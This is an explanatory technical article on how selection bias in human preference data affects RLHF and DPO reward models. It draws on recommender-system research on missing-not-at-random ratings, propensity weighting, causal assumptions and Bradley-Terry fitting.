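# Selection bias in human preference data for training language models

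## Preference data and the problem of missing judgments

Preference data are records of which response to a prompt people judged better. Developers use them to train language models for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving advice or explaining something in a tone that readers like. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

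People judge only a tiny part of what a model could write. Even a one-line prompt has more possible replies than anyone could list, and a dataset typically holds a judgment on two of them. The selection isn't random, because a developer picks the models that write the replies, someone picks the prompt, and in a consumer product the user decides whether to record a preference at all. Selection bias is the error that results when the judgments in the dataset differ systematically from those people would have given on everything left out. Builders of recommender systems, which suggest songs or films, faced a similar problem with star ratings years earlier and have a set of methods for dealing with it.

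### From one prompt to a trained model

The usual RLHF recipe dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a developer first teaches a model to follow instructions, then trains a second model to score responses, using human comparisons, and finally uses reinforcement learning to shift the first model toward responses that score well.

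*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL replies "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's reply.

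A *policy* is a language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *sampling policy* is the model or mix of models that produced the responses people judged, in this case a mix that includes Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-4. A *preference pair* consists of the two responses and the user's choice between them, with $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser.

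Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* describes several ways to collect preferences. A paid annotator may talk with a model and choose between two replies at the end. ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two completions side by side, and other products only let users rate a single reply thumbs up or thumbs down. Some annotators record how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

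Lambert points out that the winning response is only better than the alternative shown, and both can be wrong. In the South African pair, the user preferred GPT-4's reply to "Jacob Zuma", but the data doesn't show how the same user would have judged the bare answer "Cyril Ramaphosa", which was not in the pair. The warning and the advice to check a source may have helped GPT-4's reply, or they may have been padding that the user tolerated because the name was right.

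The next step turns the pairs into a *reward model*, which gives any response a score $r(x, y)$. The standard link between scores and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss over the $n$ pairs in the dataset:

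$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

Training on each pair raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The change is large when the current scores have the order wrong and small when the winner already leads by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues note that the loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt does not change it. A score of 4 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

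The sum also includes only responses that appeared in a pair. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, so it will score any response, including "Cyril Ramaphosa" on its own. No term in the loss compares that score with a person's opinion.

In the last step the developer trains the policy to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a fixed *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

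$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The reference model is typically the model at the end of instruction training. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward responses that the reward model scores too highly.

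The Bradley–Terry loss fits the reward model to responses from the sampling policy, but this formula uses the reward model to score responses from the policy under training. The reference model may also differ from the sampling policy. A developer who trained a new model on the PRISM pair would probably use that model's starting point as the reference, so the penalty would keep the policy close to a model whose responses nobody had compared.

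*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and puts a ratio of probabilities where the score used to be:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)} \right)$$

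The substitution works because, for the policy that maximizes the penalized objective above, the reward equals this log-ratio plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO has fewer components, but it learns from the same pairs, so it is missing the same judgments.

### Where human comparisons still enter in 2026

In 2023, *post-training*, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text, mostly meant RLHF. Lambert now describes RLHF as one piece among several. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, preference tuning shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Missing judgments are largely not a problem for these checkable tasks, because the program can grade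 every response the policy produces.

Elsewhere, AI judges do much of the grading. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to judge quality, describes preferences and rubrics (written criteria for scoring a response) as the two dominant forms of supervision in domains without verifiable rewards. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of notes on the DeepSeek-V4 model, the model under training acts as its own judge on hard-to-verify tasks, and the developers need very little human annotation.

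Price explains much of the shift from human to AI judgments. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, a 2026 course lecture, estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. The lecture also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgments are consistent but contain systematic errors. The later studies that Lambert cites favor sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI. No study has established the right balance across all domains.

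Developers still use human comparisons. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), on Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the training material and states that a chat may be used for training if the user submits feedback on it, for instance with the thumbs buttons. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* names AI trainers, red teamers (people who test a model for harms), employees and consenting users as sources of feedback for RLHF. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users, human trainers and researchers, along with synthetic data.

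These documents establish that training uses human judgments, but not how many, or how a particular comparison came to be made. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This makes selection bias harder to audit, because selection happens during collection.

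AI judges reduce the problem of missing judgments but don't eliminate it. An AI judge can score responses from the current policy for less than a cent each, so fewer responses go ungraded. However, checking whether the judge agrees with people requires human judgments, which exist only for responses that someone saw.

### Three ways for a rating to be missing

A recommender system's data fit in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and most cells are blank. Statisticians classify missing data by what the pattern of blanks depends on. $X$ denotes the complete table of ratings, including those nobody gave, and $R$ denotes a table of the same shape that marks each cell as filled or blank.

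Ratings are *missing completely at random* if the pattern of blanks $R$ is independent of the ratings $X$, so that $P(R \mid X) = P(R)$. This would be true for a radio service that picked songs at random and got a rating for every song it played.

Ratings are *missing at random* if the pattern of missing ratings depends only on recorded values, that is, if $P(R \mid X) = P(R \mid X^{\text{obs}})$, where $X^{\text{obs}}$ is the filled part of the table. Despite the name, the blanks can be highly systematic. Suppose the service plays more jazz to listeners who have rated jazz highly, and listeners rate every song they hear. Many rock ratings will be missing from a jazz lover's row, but the earlier ratings that caused this are all in the table.

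Ratings are *missing not at random* (MNAR) when the chance that a rating is missing depends on what the rating would have been, even after accounting for all the recorded data. For example, if a listener rates the songs they love but not the ones they find dull, the missing ratings are MNAR.

When ratings are missing at random, the probability of the observed data splits into two factors, $P(R \mid X^{\text{obs}})\,P(X^{\text{obs}})$. The first describes which ratings are missing, and an analyst can ignore it when fitting the second if the two share no parameters. A good model of the ratings can then learn from the observed ratings alone, although a plain average of them may still be wrong, as it would be for the jazz lover, whose ratings are mostly of jazz. When ratings are missing not at random (MNAR), the probability does not split this way, and a model that ignores the missing ratings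 fits the wrong likelihood.

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) looked for the effect among real listeners. In August and September 2006 they recruited users of LaunchCast, a Yahoo! internet radio service where people could rate the current song from one to five. Each participant rated ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000. The main analysis covers 5,400 participants who already had at least ten ratings on the service, so it could compare songs people had chosen to rate with songs they had not chosen.

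Ratings of four and five were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs participants chose to rate. In about 1,700 cases a participant had rated the same song both by choice and as part of the random set, and the two ratings agreed well, so changes in taste do not explain the gap. People had chosen to hear and rate songs they liked, so their average rating overstated how much they would like a song picked at random.

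Marlin and colleagues acknowledge that the gap alone does not prove the ratings were MNAR. LaunchCast let listeners use ratings to influence what their stations played, so a rich enough model of those earlier ratings might account for some or all of the gap. A survey of the same people gives more direct evidence. In it, 94% said they rate songs they love "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. Almost 65% said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. These answers are self-reported and come from users who volunteered by clicking a link, but they describe the dependence that the missing-at-random assumption rules out. Adding a simple model of that dependence also improved predictions on the random songs.

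### Propensity, and what it can undo

*Propensity* is the probability that a given item is shown, or that a judgment of it is recorded. The item is a response for a language model and a song for LaunchCast, where propensity is the probability that a listener's rating of the song is recorded.

A hypothetical listener would give five stars to 100 of 1,000 songs and two stars to the other 900, so her true average is 2.3. She rates half of the songs she loves and one in twenty of the rest. The service therefore receives 50 fives and 45 twos, which average about 3.6. An analyst who knew her propensities to rate each group, 0.5 and 0.05, could recover the true average by weighting each two-star rating ten times as heavily as each five-star rating.

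The analyst does not know them, however, and cannot work them out from the 95 ratings. A different listener, who loves 526 of the songs and rates about one song in ten at random, would submit nearly the same 95 ratings, and 3.6 would be her correct average. To tell the two listeners apart, the analyst needs something from outside the table, such as the ten random songs in the LaunchCast study or an assumption about how people decide what to rate.

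More ratings of the same sort do not help either. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), separates a model's error on the ratings it has from its error over all user-item pairs. If users choose what to rate, the two errors can have different minima, and a larger dataset only leads the model more reliably to the wrong one. The bias can also reinforce itself, since a recommender's suggestions shape what people hear and therefore rate next. The remedies listed in the survey include weighting by propensity, filling in missing ratings with predictions, and combining the two. Chen and colleagues suggest collecting some data at random to break the feedback loop.

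A preference dataset also contains judgments only of the responses that annotators were shown. LaunchCast's researchers could sample songs at random from a catalogue, but language models have no equivalent. A response sampled uniformly from all possible text would be gibberish, and the responses that matter change during training. These differences raise the question of whether this is still the same problem and whether the same remedies work.

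## Writing down how a response comes to be judged

Whether recommender methods suit a preference dataset depends on how its judgments came about. The *selection mechanism* is the process that determines which prompts, responses and judgments enter the dataset. A developer can describe it by listing the stages at which any of these can drop out and giving each stage a probability.

### The stages of selection

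*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built an open dataset of about 40,000 preference pairs. Two vendors recruited more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, requiring a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. The prompts came from two public collections of chatbot conversations, which the team sampled by language, or by topic and complexity. Two different models from a pool of seventeen answered each prompt. The team filtered out unsafe material and had three to five annotators judge each remaining pair. It then dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much, or which any of them had marked as having no valid response.

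Most collections go through some version of these stages. Let $a$ stand for a person, and $\ell$ for the preference that person would state if asked to compare responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$. Models $m$ and $m'$ write the two responses. The chance that this judgment enters the dataset is a product of seven factors:

$$
\begin{aligned}
& P(a) && \text{who takes part} \\
\times\; & P(x \mid a) && \text{what they ask} \\
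\times\; & P(m, m' \mid x) && \text{which models answer} \\
\times\; & \pi_m(y \mid x)\,\pi_{m'}(y' \mid x) && \text{which responses they produce} \\
\times\; & P(\text{shown} \mid x, y, y') && \text{which pair the person sees} \\
\times\; & P(\text{judged} \mid a, x, y, y', \ell) && \text{whether the person gives a judgment} \\
\times\; & P(\text{kept} \mid a, x, y, y', \ell) && \text{whether the developer keeps it}
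\end{aligned}
$$

A developer that runs its own collection can know the middle three factors. Its software picks the models and the pairs, so it only has to log those choices. It can also compute the probability of each response, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible token a probability:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

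Anyone with the model's weights can calculate the probability of a finished response by running it back through the model and multiplying the token probabilities. The sampling settings belong in the log too, since they change these probabilities. A higher temperature, for example, makes unlikely tokens more likely. If a response comes from another company's model that does not report token probabilities, the response's probability is unknown.

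A company usually has to estimate the first two factors. It can do this by comparing its annotators or users with the people it wants to serve, but only on traits it has recorded. It knows the last factor exactly if it writes down its rule for discarding judgments.

The remaining step is the decision to give a judgment. Paid annotators who have to answer do so with probability close to one. With volunteers, a company can count how many people answer, but it can't tell how the answer rate depends on $\ell$, because it learns $\ell$ only from those who answer.

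Public datasets often lack the records an outsider would need to fill in these factors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that an analyst can typically see the prompt, the responses, the label and often a timestamp. Reliable annotator IDs are less common. Logs of how tasks reached particular annotators are often missing, as are records of workload, breaks and what an annotator had read beforehand.

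Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that sustained stress changes what annotators prefer, but they have not yet tested this. *Users as Annotators* (2025) addresses a similar worry, that app users have no incentive to choose carefully and may click at random. Either problem would make the collected labels less reliable, but stress or carelessness becomes a selection problem only if it also affects which pairs a person sees or skips.

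### When missing labels are missing at random

Suppose a company samples two responses from its own model for each prompt, assigns each pair to an annotator at random, requires an answer and keeps every label. The preference $\ell$ then has no influence on any of the seven factors. By Bayes' rule, the labels in the dataset relate to the labels people would give in general as follows:

$$P(\ell \mid x, y, y', \text{selected}) = P(\ell \mid x, y, y') \times \frac{P(\text{selected} \mid x, y, y', \ell)}{P(\text{selected} \mid x, y, y')}$$

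If selection does not depend on $\ell$ given the text, the fraction equals one. The recorded labels are then a fair sample of annotators' opinions about the pairs they saw, and the uncollected labels are missing at random.

This holds even when the selection is very lopsided. If the company sent annotators only responses of more than 500 words, it would have no judgments of short answers, just as the jazz lover's row had few ratings of rock. But the cause of the gap would be in the recorded text. If the company treated the dataset as MNAR, it would try to model its annotators' motives when it actually lacks judgments of short answers. The gap can still do a lot of damage, because the reward model has to extrapolate from judgments of long answers to short ones.

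Public preference data can lose this property at the last stage, when pairs are dropped. HelpSteer3-Preference's rule for dropping pairs depends on the judgments themselves, so the dropped labels may be missing not at random (MNAR) for someone who has only the published pairs. A developer that kept those labels is not missing them.

A dataset also becomes MNAR when people's opinions of the replies affect whether they choose to judge them. Suppose 10,000 app users see the same two replies. Of the 6,000 who prefer the short reply, 2% vote. The other 4,000 prefer the detailed reply and feel more strongly, so 6% of them vote. The company receives 120 votes for the short reply and 240 for the detailed one, and wrongly concludes that two-thirds of its users prefer detail.

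Under the Bradley–Terry model, this error has a simple form. The log-odds of a recorded win for $y$ are

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') + \log \frac{P(\text{judged} \mid y \text{ preferred})}{P(\text{judged} \mid y' \text{ preferred})}$$

The short reply's true lead is $\log(6{,}000/4{,}000)$, or about 0.4. The second term is $\log(0.02/0.06)$, or about −1.1, so the reward model learns a lead of −0.7. Training fits the sum of the two terms, and the votes don't contain enough information to separate them. If both groups had voted at the same rate, even one in a thousand, the second term would be zero.

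Some products record only actions such as copying a reply. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models a copy as a preference multiplied by a decision to act.

Judgments can also be missing not at random (MNAR) when every user asked for a judgment gives one, if an unrecorded trait affects both what people ask and what they prefer. Imagine an app where 10% of users are doctors, who write 80% of the questions about drug interactions. For these questions, 90% of doctors prefer a technical answer, but only 30% of other users do. If each user compares two replies to their own question, the technical answer wins 78% of the time. If the app gave the same questions to users picked at random, it would win 36% of the time. The missing judgments are those of users who didn't ask these questions. They differ from the recorded ones because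 fewer of those users are doctors, and the dataset doesn't record who is a doctor.

The 78% figure is right if the model will keep answering the same mix of people, but wrong if the company wants to know what non-doctors prefer or expects a different mix after launching in a new market. Recording each user's profession would make this a missing-at-random problem again, provided enough non-doctors had asked such questions.

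### A causal account

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyze this kind of bias with the theory behind drug trials. Each patient in a trial has one outcome with the drug and another without it, but researchers observe only one. In their paper, the treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the preference label. Each person has a *potential outcome* $L(x; y, y')$ for every prompt $x$ and pair of responses $y$ and $y'$, which is the label they would give if shown them. A reward model has to predict these labels for pairs that nobody saw.

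Three assumptions are enough to learn the average potential outcome from recorded data. *Consistency* means that the recorded label is the one the person would give to the pair they actually saw. *Unconfoundedness* means that people's potential labels are independent of which texts they get to judge. *Positivity* means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing. If all three hold, then

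$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X = x, Y = y, Y' = y']$$

so the average label among the people who saw a pair equals the average label that everyone would give it.

Positivity is little help with language, because almost every possible text is absent from any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply the requirement to features such as topic, tone and correctness instead of to texts. They assume that a limited set of features determines the reward, and that every combination of those features can occur. A reward model can then predict the reward for a new response from earlier responses with the same features. The second assumption can easily fail because features tend to be correlated, as when complete answers are rarely short.

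They tested how fragile it is on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined a true reward that weights truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, then trained each reward model on 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the two scores. When the scores were uncorrelated in training, accuracy was 69.3% on new pairs like those in training and 64.5% on pairs where the two qualities pulled in opposite directions. At a correlation of 0.9, accuracy fell only to 67.6% on pairs like those in training, but to 57.8% on pairs where the qualities conflicted. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

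A *confounder* is a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome, as being a doctor did in the drug example. To study one, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged responses to one set of prompts for helpfulness and responses to another set for harmlessness. The two sets contain different kinds of prompt, so a person's objective is tied to what they ask. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) extended the dataset with synthetic labels for each set based on the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary the share of training examples in which the prompt matched the objective, from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (the original data).

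They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 examples at each level, and told all of them which objective applied. The base model received the objective as an extra input. The multihead model learned one description of the text and passed it to a separate scorer for each objective. The adversarial model added a penalty if the objective could be guessed from that description, to discourage the model from relying on the type of prompt. The test that matters uses mismatched examples, such as a prompt from the harmlessness set judged for helpfulness:

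| Training examples with matching prompt and objective | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The adversarial model kept some of its advantage as long as the training data contained a few mismatched examples, but lost it when there were none. On matched examples, accuracy rose with confounding, reaching 68.4% for the adversarial model at 100% confounding. A developer who tested only on held-out data from the same collection would see this higher accuracy and not detect the problem.

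The experiment's conditions are easier than those of most real data collection, because the models were given each annotator's objective. They still failed, because of a lack of overlap between objectives and prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers usually can't observe users' objectives, and suggest asking people for the reasons behind their choices or inferring objectives from past behavior. They regard random assignment of prompts and responses across a representative population as the gold standard.

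Siththaranjan and colleagues show what can happen when the objective isn't recorded. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. The figure was 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels, and 25.1% for one trained on both sets with nothing to indicate which set each label came from.

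They also offer a check that an auditor can run without data on the missing variable. Their reward model outputs a mean and a spread for each response, which the auditor can use to estimate how much of the variation in scores the text explains. That share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the mixture. A low share suggests that something outside the text is affecting the labels, though it doesn't show what.

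### How far the recommender comparison holds

For a finite table of $U$ users and $I$ items, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, estimate a recommender's average error by dividing each observed error $\delta_{u,i}$ by the propensity $P_{u,i}$ of that rating:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{U \cdot I} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}} \frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

The estimate is right on average if every propensity is above zero. One of their datasets covers 290 people and 300 coats, a table of 87,000 cells that the group could have filled completely given enough time. No one could fill such a table for language. If a model gives each token of a 200-token reply a probability of 0.7, the whole reply has a probability of about $10^{-31}$, and dividing by numbers that small makes an estimate useless. Corrections for language models instead use the ratio of a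 response's probabilities under two policies, where the small factors can largely cancel.

Those probabilities are easier to find out for language models. Schnabel and colleagues distinguish an experimental setting, in which the system controls what people see and the propensities are therefore known, from an observational one, in which users choose for themselves and an analyst has to estimate the propensities. For the coats, they estimated propensities from records such as a shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. For the LaunchCast ratings, they also needed some of the ratings of randomly chosen songs. Weighting by these estimates cut the mean squared error on random songs from 1.89 to 0.99, so estimated propensities can help a great deal.

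Recommender methods for estimating propensities fail when something unrecorded, such as a friend's advice, drives the choice of what to rate. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) shows that this biases both weighting and doubly robust methods, which combine weighting with predicted ratings. A language model's token probabilities don't solve this, because they describe how the response was written, not why someone judged it. The recommender methods are most relevant to voluntary feedback and mostly unnecessary for a paid project that labels every pair.

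Selection also affects comparisons differently from star ratings. Listeners who rate only songs they love inflate a service's average rating, but chatbot users who vote only when both replies are good don't necessarily distort a comparison. The bias term above is zero as long as the decision to vote doesn't depend on which reply wins.

On the other hand, comparisons lose information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Mentioning a grant for low-income students slightly annoys most users but is extremely valuable to the rest. Numerical ratings could record that difference, and their average could favor mentioning the grant. In comparisons, the reply that mentions it loses most of its votes. When people differ in unrecorded ways and pairs are drawn uniformly, a Bradley–Terry reward model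 ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so random assignment doesn't fix the problem.

The last difference is the target of the correction. Chen and colleagues note that recommender researchers often give every user-item pair equal weight, which fixes the target in advance. Schnabel and colleagues also estimate how well a new set of recommendations would do, but those recommendations come from the same catalog. A random sample of LaunchCast's songs remains a fair sample whichever recommender the service uses. In RLHF the policy keeps changing, so judgments that represented its responses last week may not represent them now.

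### A selection table for two datasets

Consider two imaginary companies. One hires 300 annotators to compare 20,000 pairs of responses. The other runs a chat app with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Each could describe its selection mechanism like this:

| Stage | Paid annotators | Feedback button |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | *Estimated.* 300 people from one vendor; the company compares their country, age and expertise with those of its users. | *Estimated.* Users who allow training on their chats; the company compares them with all account holders. |
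| What they ask | *Known.* Software draws 1 in 500 of last month's prompts and assigns annotators at random. | *Partly unseen.* Users write their own prompts. The company can count topics but doesn't know users' goals. |
| Which model answers | *Known.* Two of four models, with a chance of 1/6 for each combination. | *Known.* The current model answers 90% of chats and a test version answers 10%. |
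| Which response it produces | *Computable* for the company's three models; *unknown* for the fourth, which belongs to a rival. | *Computable,* if the app logs model versions and sampling settings. |
| Which pair the person sees | *Known.* Annotators see every pair, in random order. | *Known.* There is no pair; the user sees one reply. |
| Whether the person judges | *Known overall.* Annotators skip 2% of pairs, and the company logs each skip. | *Unseen where it matters.* 1 in 200 replies gets a thumb, but the company can't tell how this depends on the user's opinion. |
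| What the company discards | *Known.* Nothing. | *Known.* Feedback from accounts that its spam filter flags. |

Labels in the paid dataset are close to missing at random. Even if every skipped label had favored the same model, one model's overall win rate over another could change by only about two percentage points. The dataset's larger weaknesses are that 300 people from one vendor may not resemble the app's users, and that its judgments cover only four models.

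For the feedback button, the company can enter only a range in the sixth row, not a single number. *PUID* (2026), a paper on recommender systems with hidden confounders, describes methods that assume a limit on how far the true propensities differ from the estimated ones, then plan for the worst case within that limit. Suppose the app receives 3,000 thumbs up and 2,000 thumbs down. If happy and unhappy users are equally likely to press a button, users liked 60% of replies. If unhappy users are three times as likely to press, users liked 82%, and if happy users are three times as likely, they liked 33%. The factor of three is a guess. To narrow the range, the company would need judgments from users it picked at random, including those who would never have pressed a button.

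## What a reward model learns about responses nobody judged

Even if a company fairly samples people's opinions of its response pairs, its reward model must also score other responses accurately, including those the trained policy will write later. How much the company can trust those scores depends on whether the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences and whether the judged responses resemble the new ones.

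### When the choice of pairs affects only precision

Suppose a language model answers a prompt in one of three styles, A, B or C. People prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Each preference corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The reward for A is therefore about 1.69 higher than the reward for C, which means people would prefer A to C 84.5% of the time. A developer can calculate this without collecting any comparisons between A and C.

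How comparisons are divided among pairs still affects precision. If a response wins with probability $p$, $n$ comparisons estimate its lead with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. With 500 comparisons of A and B and 500 of B and C, the 95% range for A's win rate over C is about 81% to 88%. With 950 of the first pair and 50 of the second, it widens to about 75% to 91%. Under both splits, the estimate approaches 84.5% as the dataset grows.

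In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general result. If some set of scores reproduces people's true preference probabilities, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss on enough data recovers those probabilities for every pair the collection process can produce. For a pair it cannot produce, such as A and C here, recovery depends on a chain of comparisons linking the two responses.

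### When the scores depend on the sampling policy

Suppose people still prefer A to B and B to C 70% of the time, but prefer C to A 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this, because the first two preferences require A to score above C. Such a cycle can arise even when each person ranks the styles consistently. It appears if 40% of people rank them A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B.

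If annotators judge only the pairs A–B and B–C, the reward model ranks A first and predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, when the true rate is 40%. If they judge only B–C and C–A, it ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 78% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. If they judge only C–A and A–B, it ranks C first. Each reward model fits its own two pairs perfectly, so testing it on held-out data from the same collection would again reveal no problem.

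Collecting all three pairs doesn't settle the matter, because the scores then depend on how often each pair appears. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze the case where both responses come independently from a sampling policy $\mu$. With unlimited data and a separate score for each response, the best Bradley–Terry fit satisfies the following equation for every response $y$ that $\mu$ can produce:

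$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

The left side is the reward model's prediction of how often $y$ beats a response from the sampling policy, and the right side is how often it actually does. In the proof, the derivative of the expected log-likelihood with respect to the score of $y$ equals $\mu(y)$ times the gap between the two sides, so the gap must be zero at the best fit.

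It follows that whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't represent people's preferences exactly, changing the sampling policy can change the reward model even if no one's opinion changes. Suppose the fitted scores give the wrong probability for some pair $y$ and $y'$. Take a second sampling policy that produces $y'$ more often and everything else half as often. The old scores gave the right average win rate for $y$ under the first policy, but the new average gives more weight to the pair with the wrong probability. The old scores therefore no longer match the average, and fitting under the second policy must give different ones.

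The equation also extends the Borda count result to sampling that isn't uniform. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the reward model ranks responses by how often they beat the sampling policy's output. For the three styles, counting a style as winning half its matches against itself, the win rates are:

| What the sampling policy writes | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
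| Each style a third of the time | 53% | 50% | 47% | A |
| A 80%, B 10%, C 10% | 51% | 36% | 56% | C |
| A 10%, B 80%, C 10% | 65% | 50% | 35% | A |
| A 10%, B 10%, C 80% | 44% | 64% | 49% | B |

A Bradley–Terry score summarizes a response's wins against the particular responses it was compared with. Training changes the policy, and therefore the responses that a new one would be compared with. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that scores fitted to the original policy's responses are inconsistent for the updated policy, and proposes reweighting the comparisons. Recommender systems don't have this problem in the same form, because a listener's star rating of a song means much the same thing whichever other songs the listener rated.

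Pukdee and colleagues extend the analysis to any way of choosing pairs, including those where the two responses are not independent. They show that, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, the expected Bradley–Terry loss equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{true preference} \,\|\, \text{predicted preference}\big)\Big]$$

Training finds the closest fit the Bradley–Terry model allows, weighting each pair by how often people compare it. When the model can't fit every pair, it fits the rarely compared ones less accurately.

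More data does not remove this error. In one synthetic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. When the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When the preferences did not follow the model, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points.

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. Because it doesn't give each response a single score, it can represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. However, it still has to extrapolate to pairs unlike any in its training data.

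### Mixed populations and average benefit

The cycle came from pooling people who want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues' college-advice example showed that pooled comparisons can also hide how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average benefit this can cost. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and assume that the user prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y) - u(y')))$. A larger $\beta$ means that users choose the response they value more with greater reliability. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the penalty in RLHF.)

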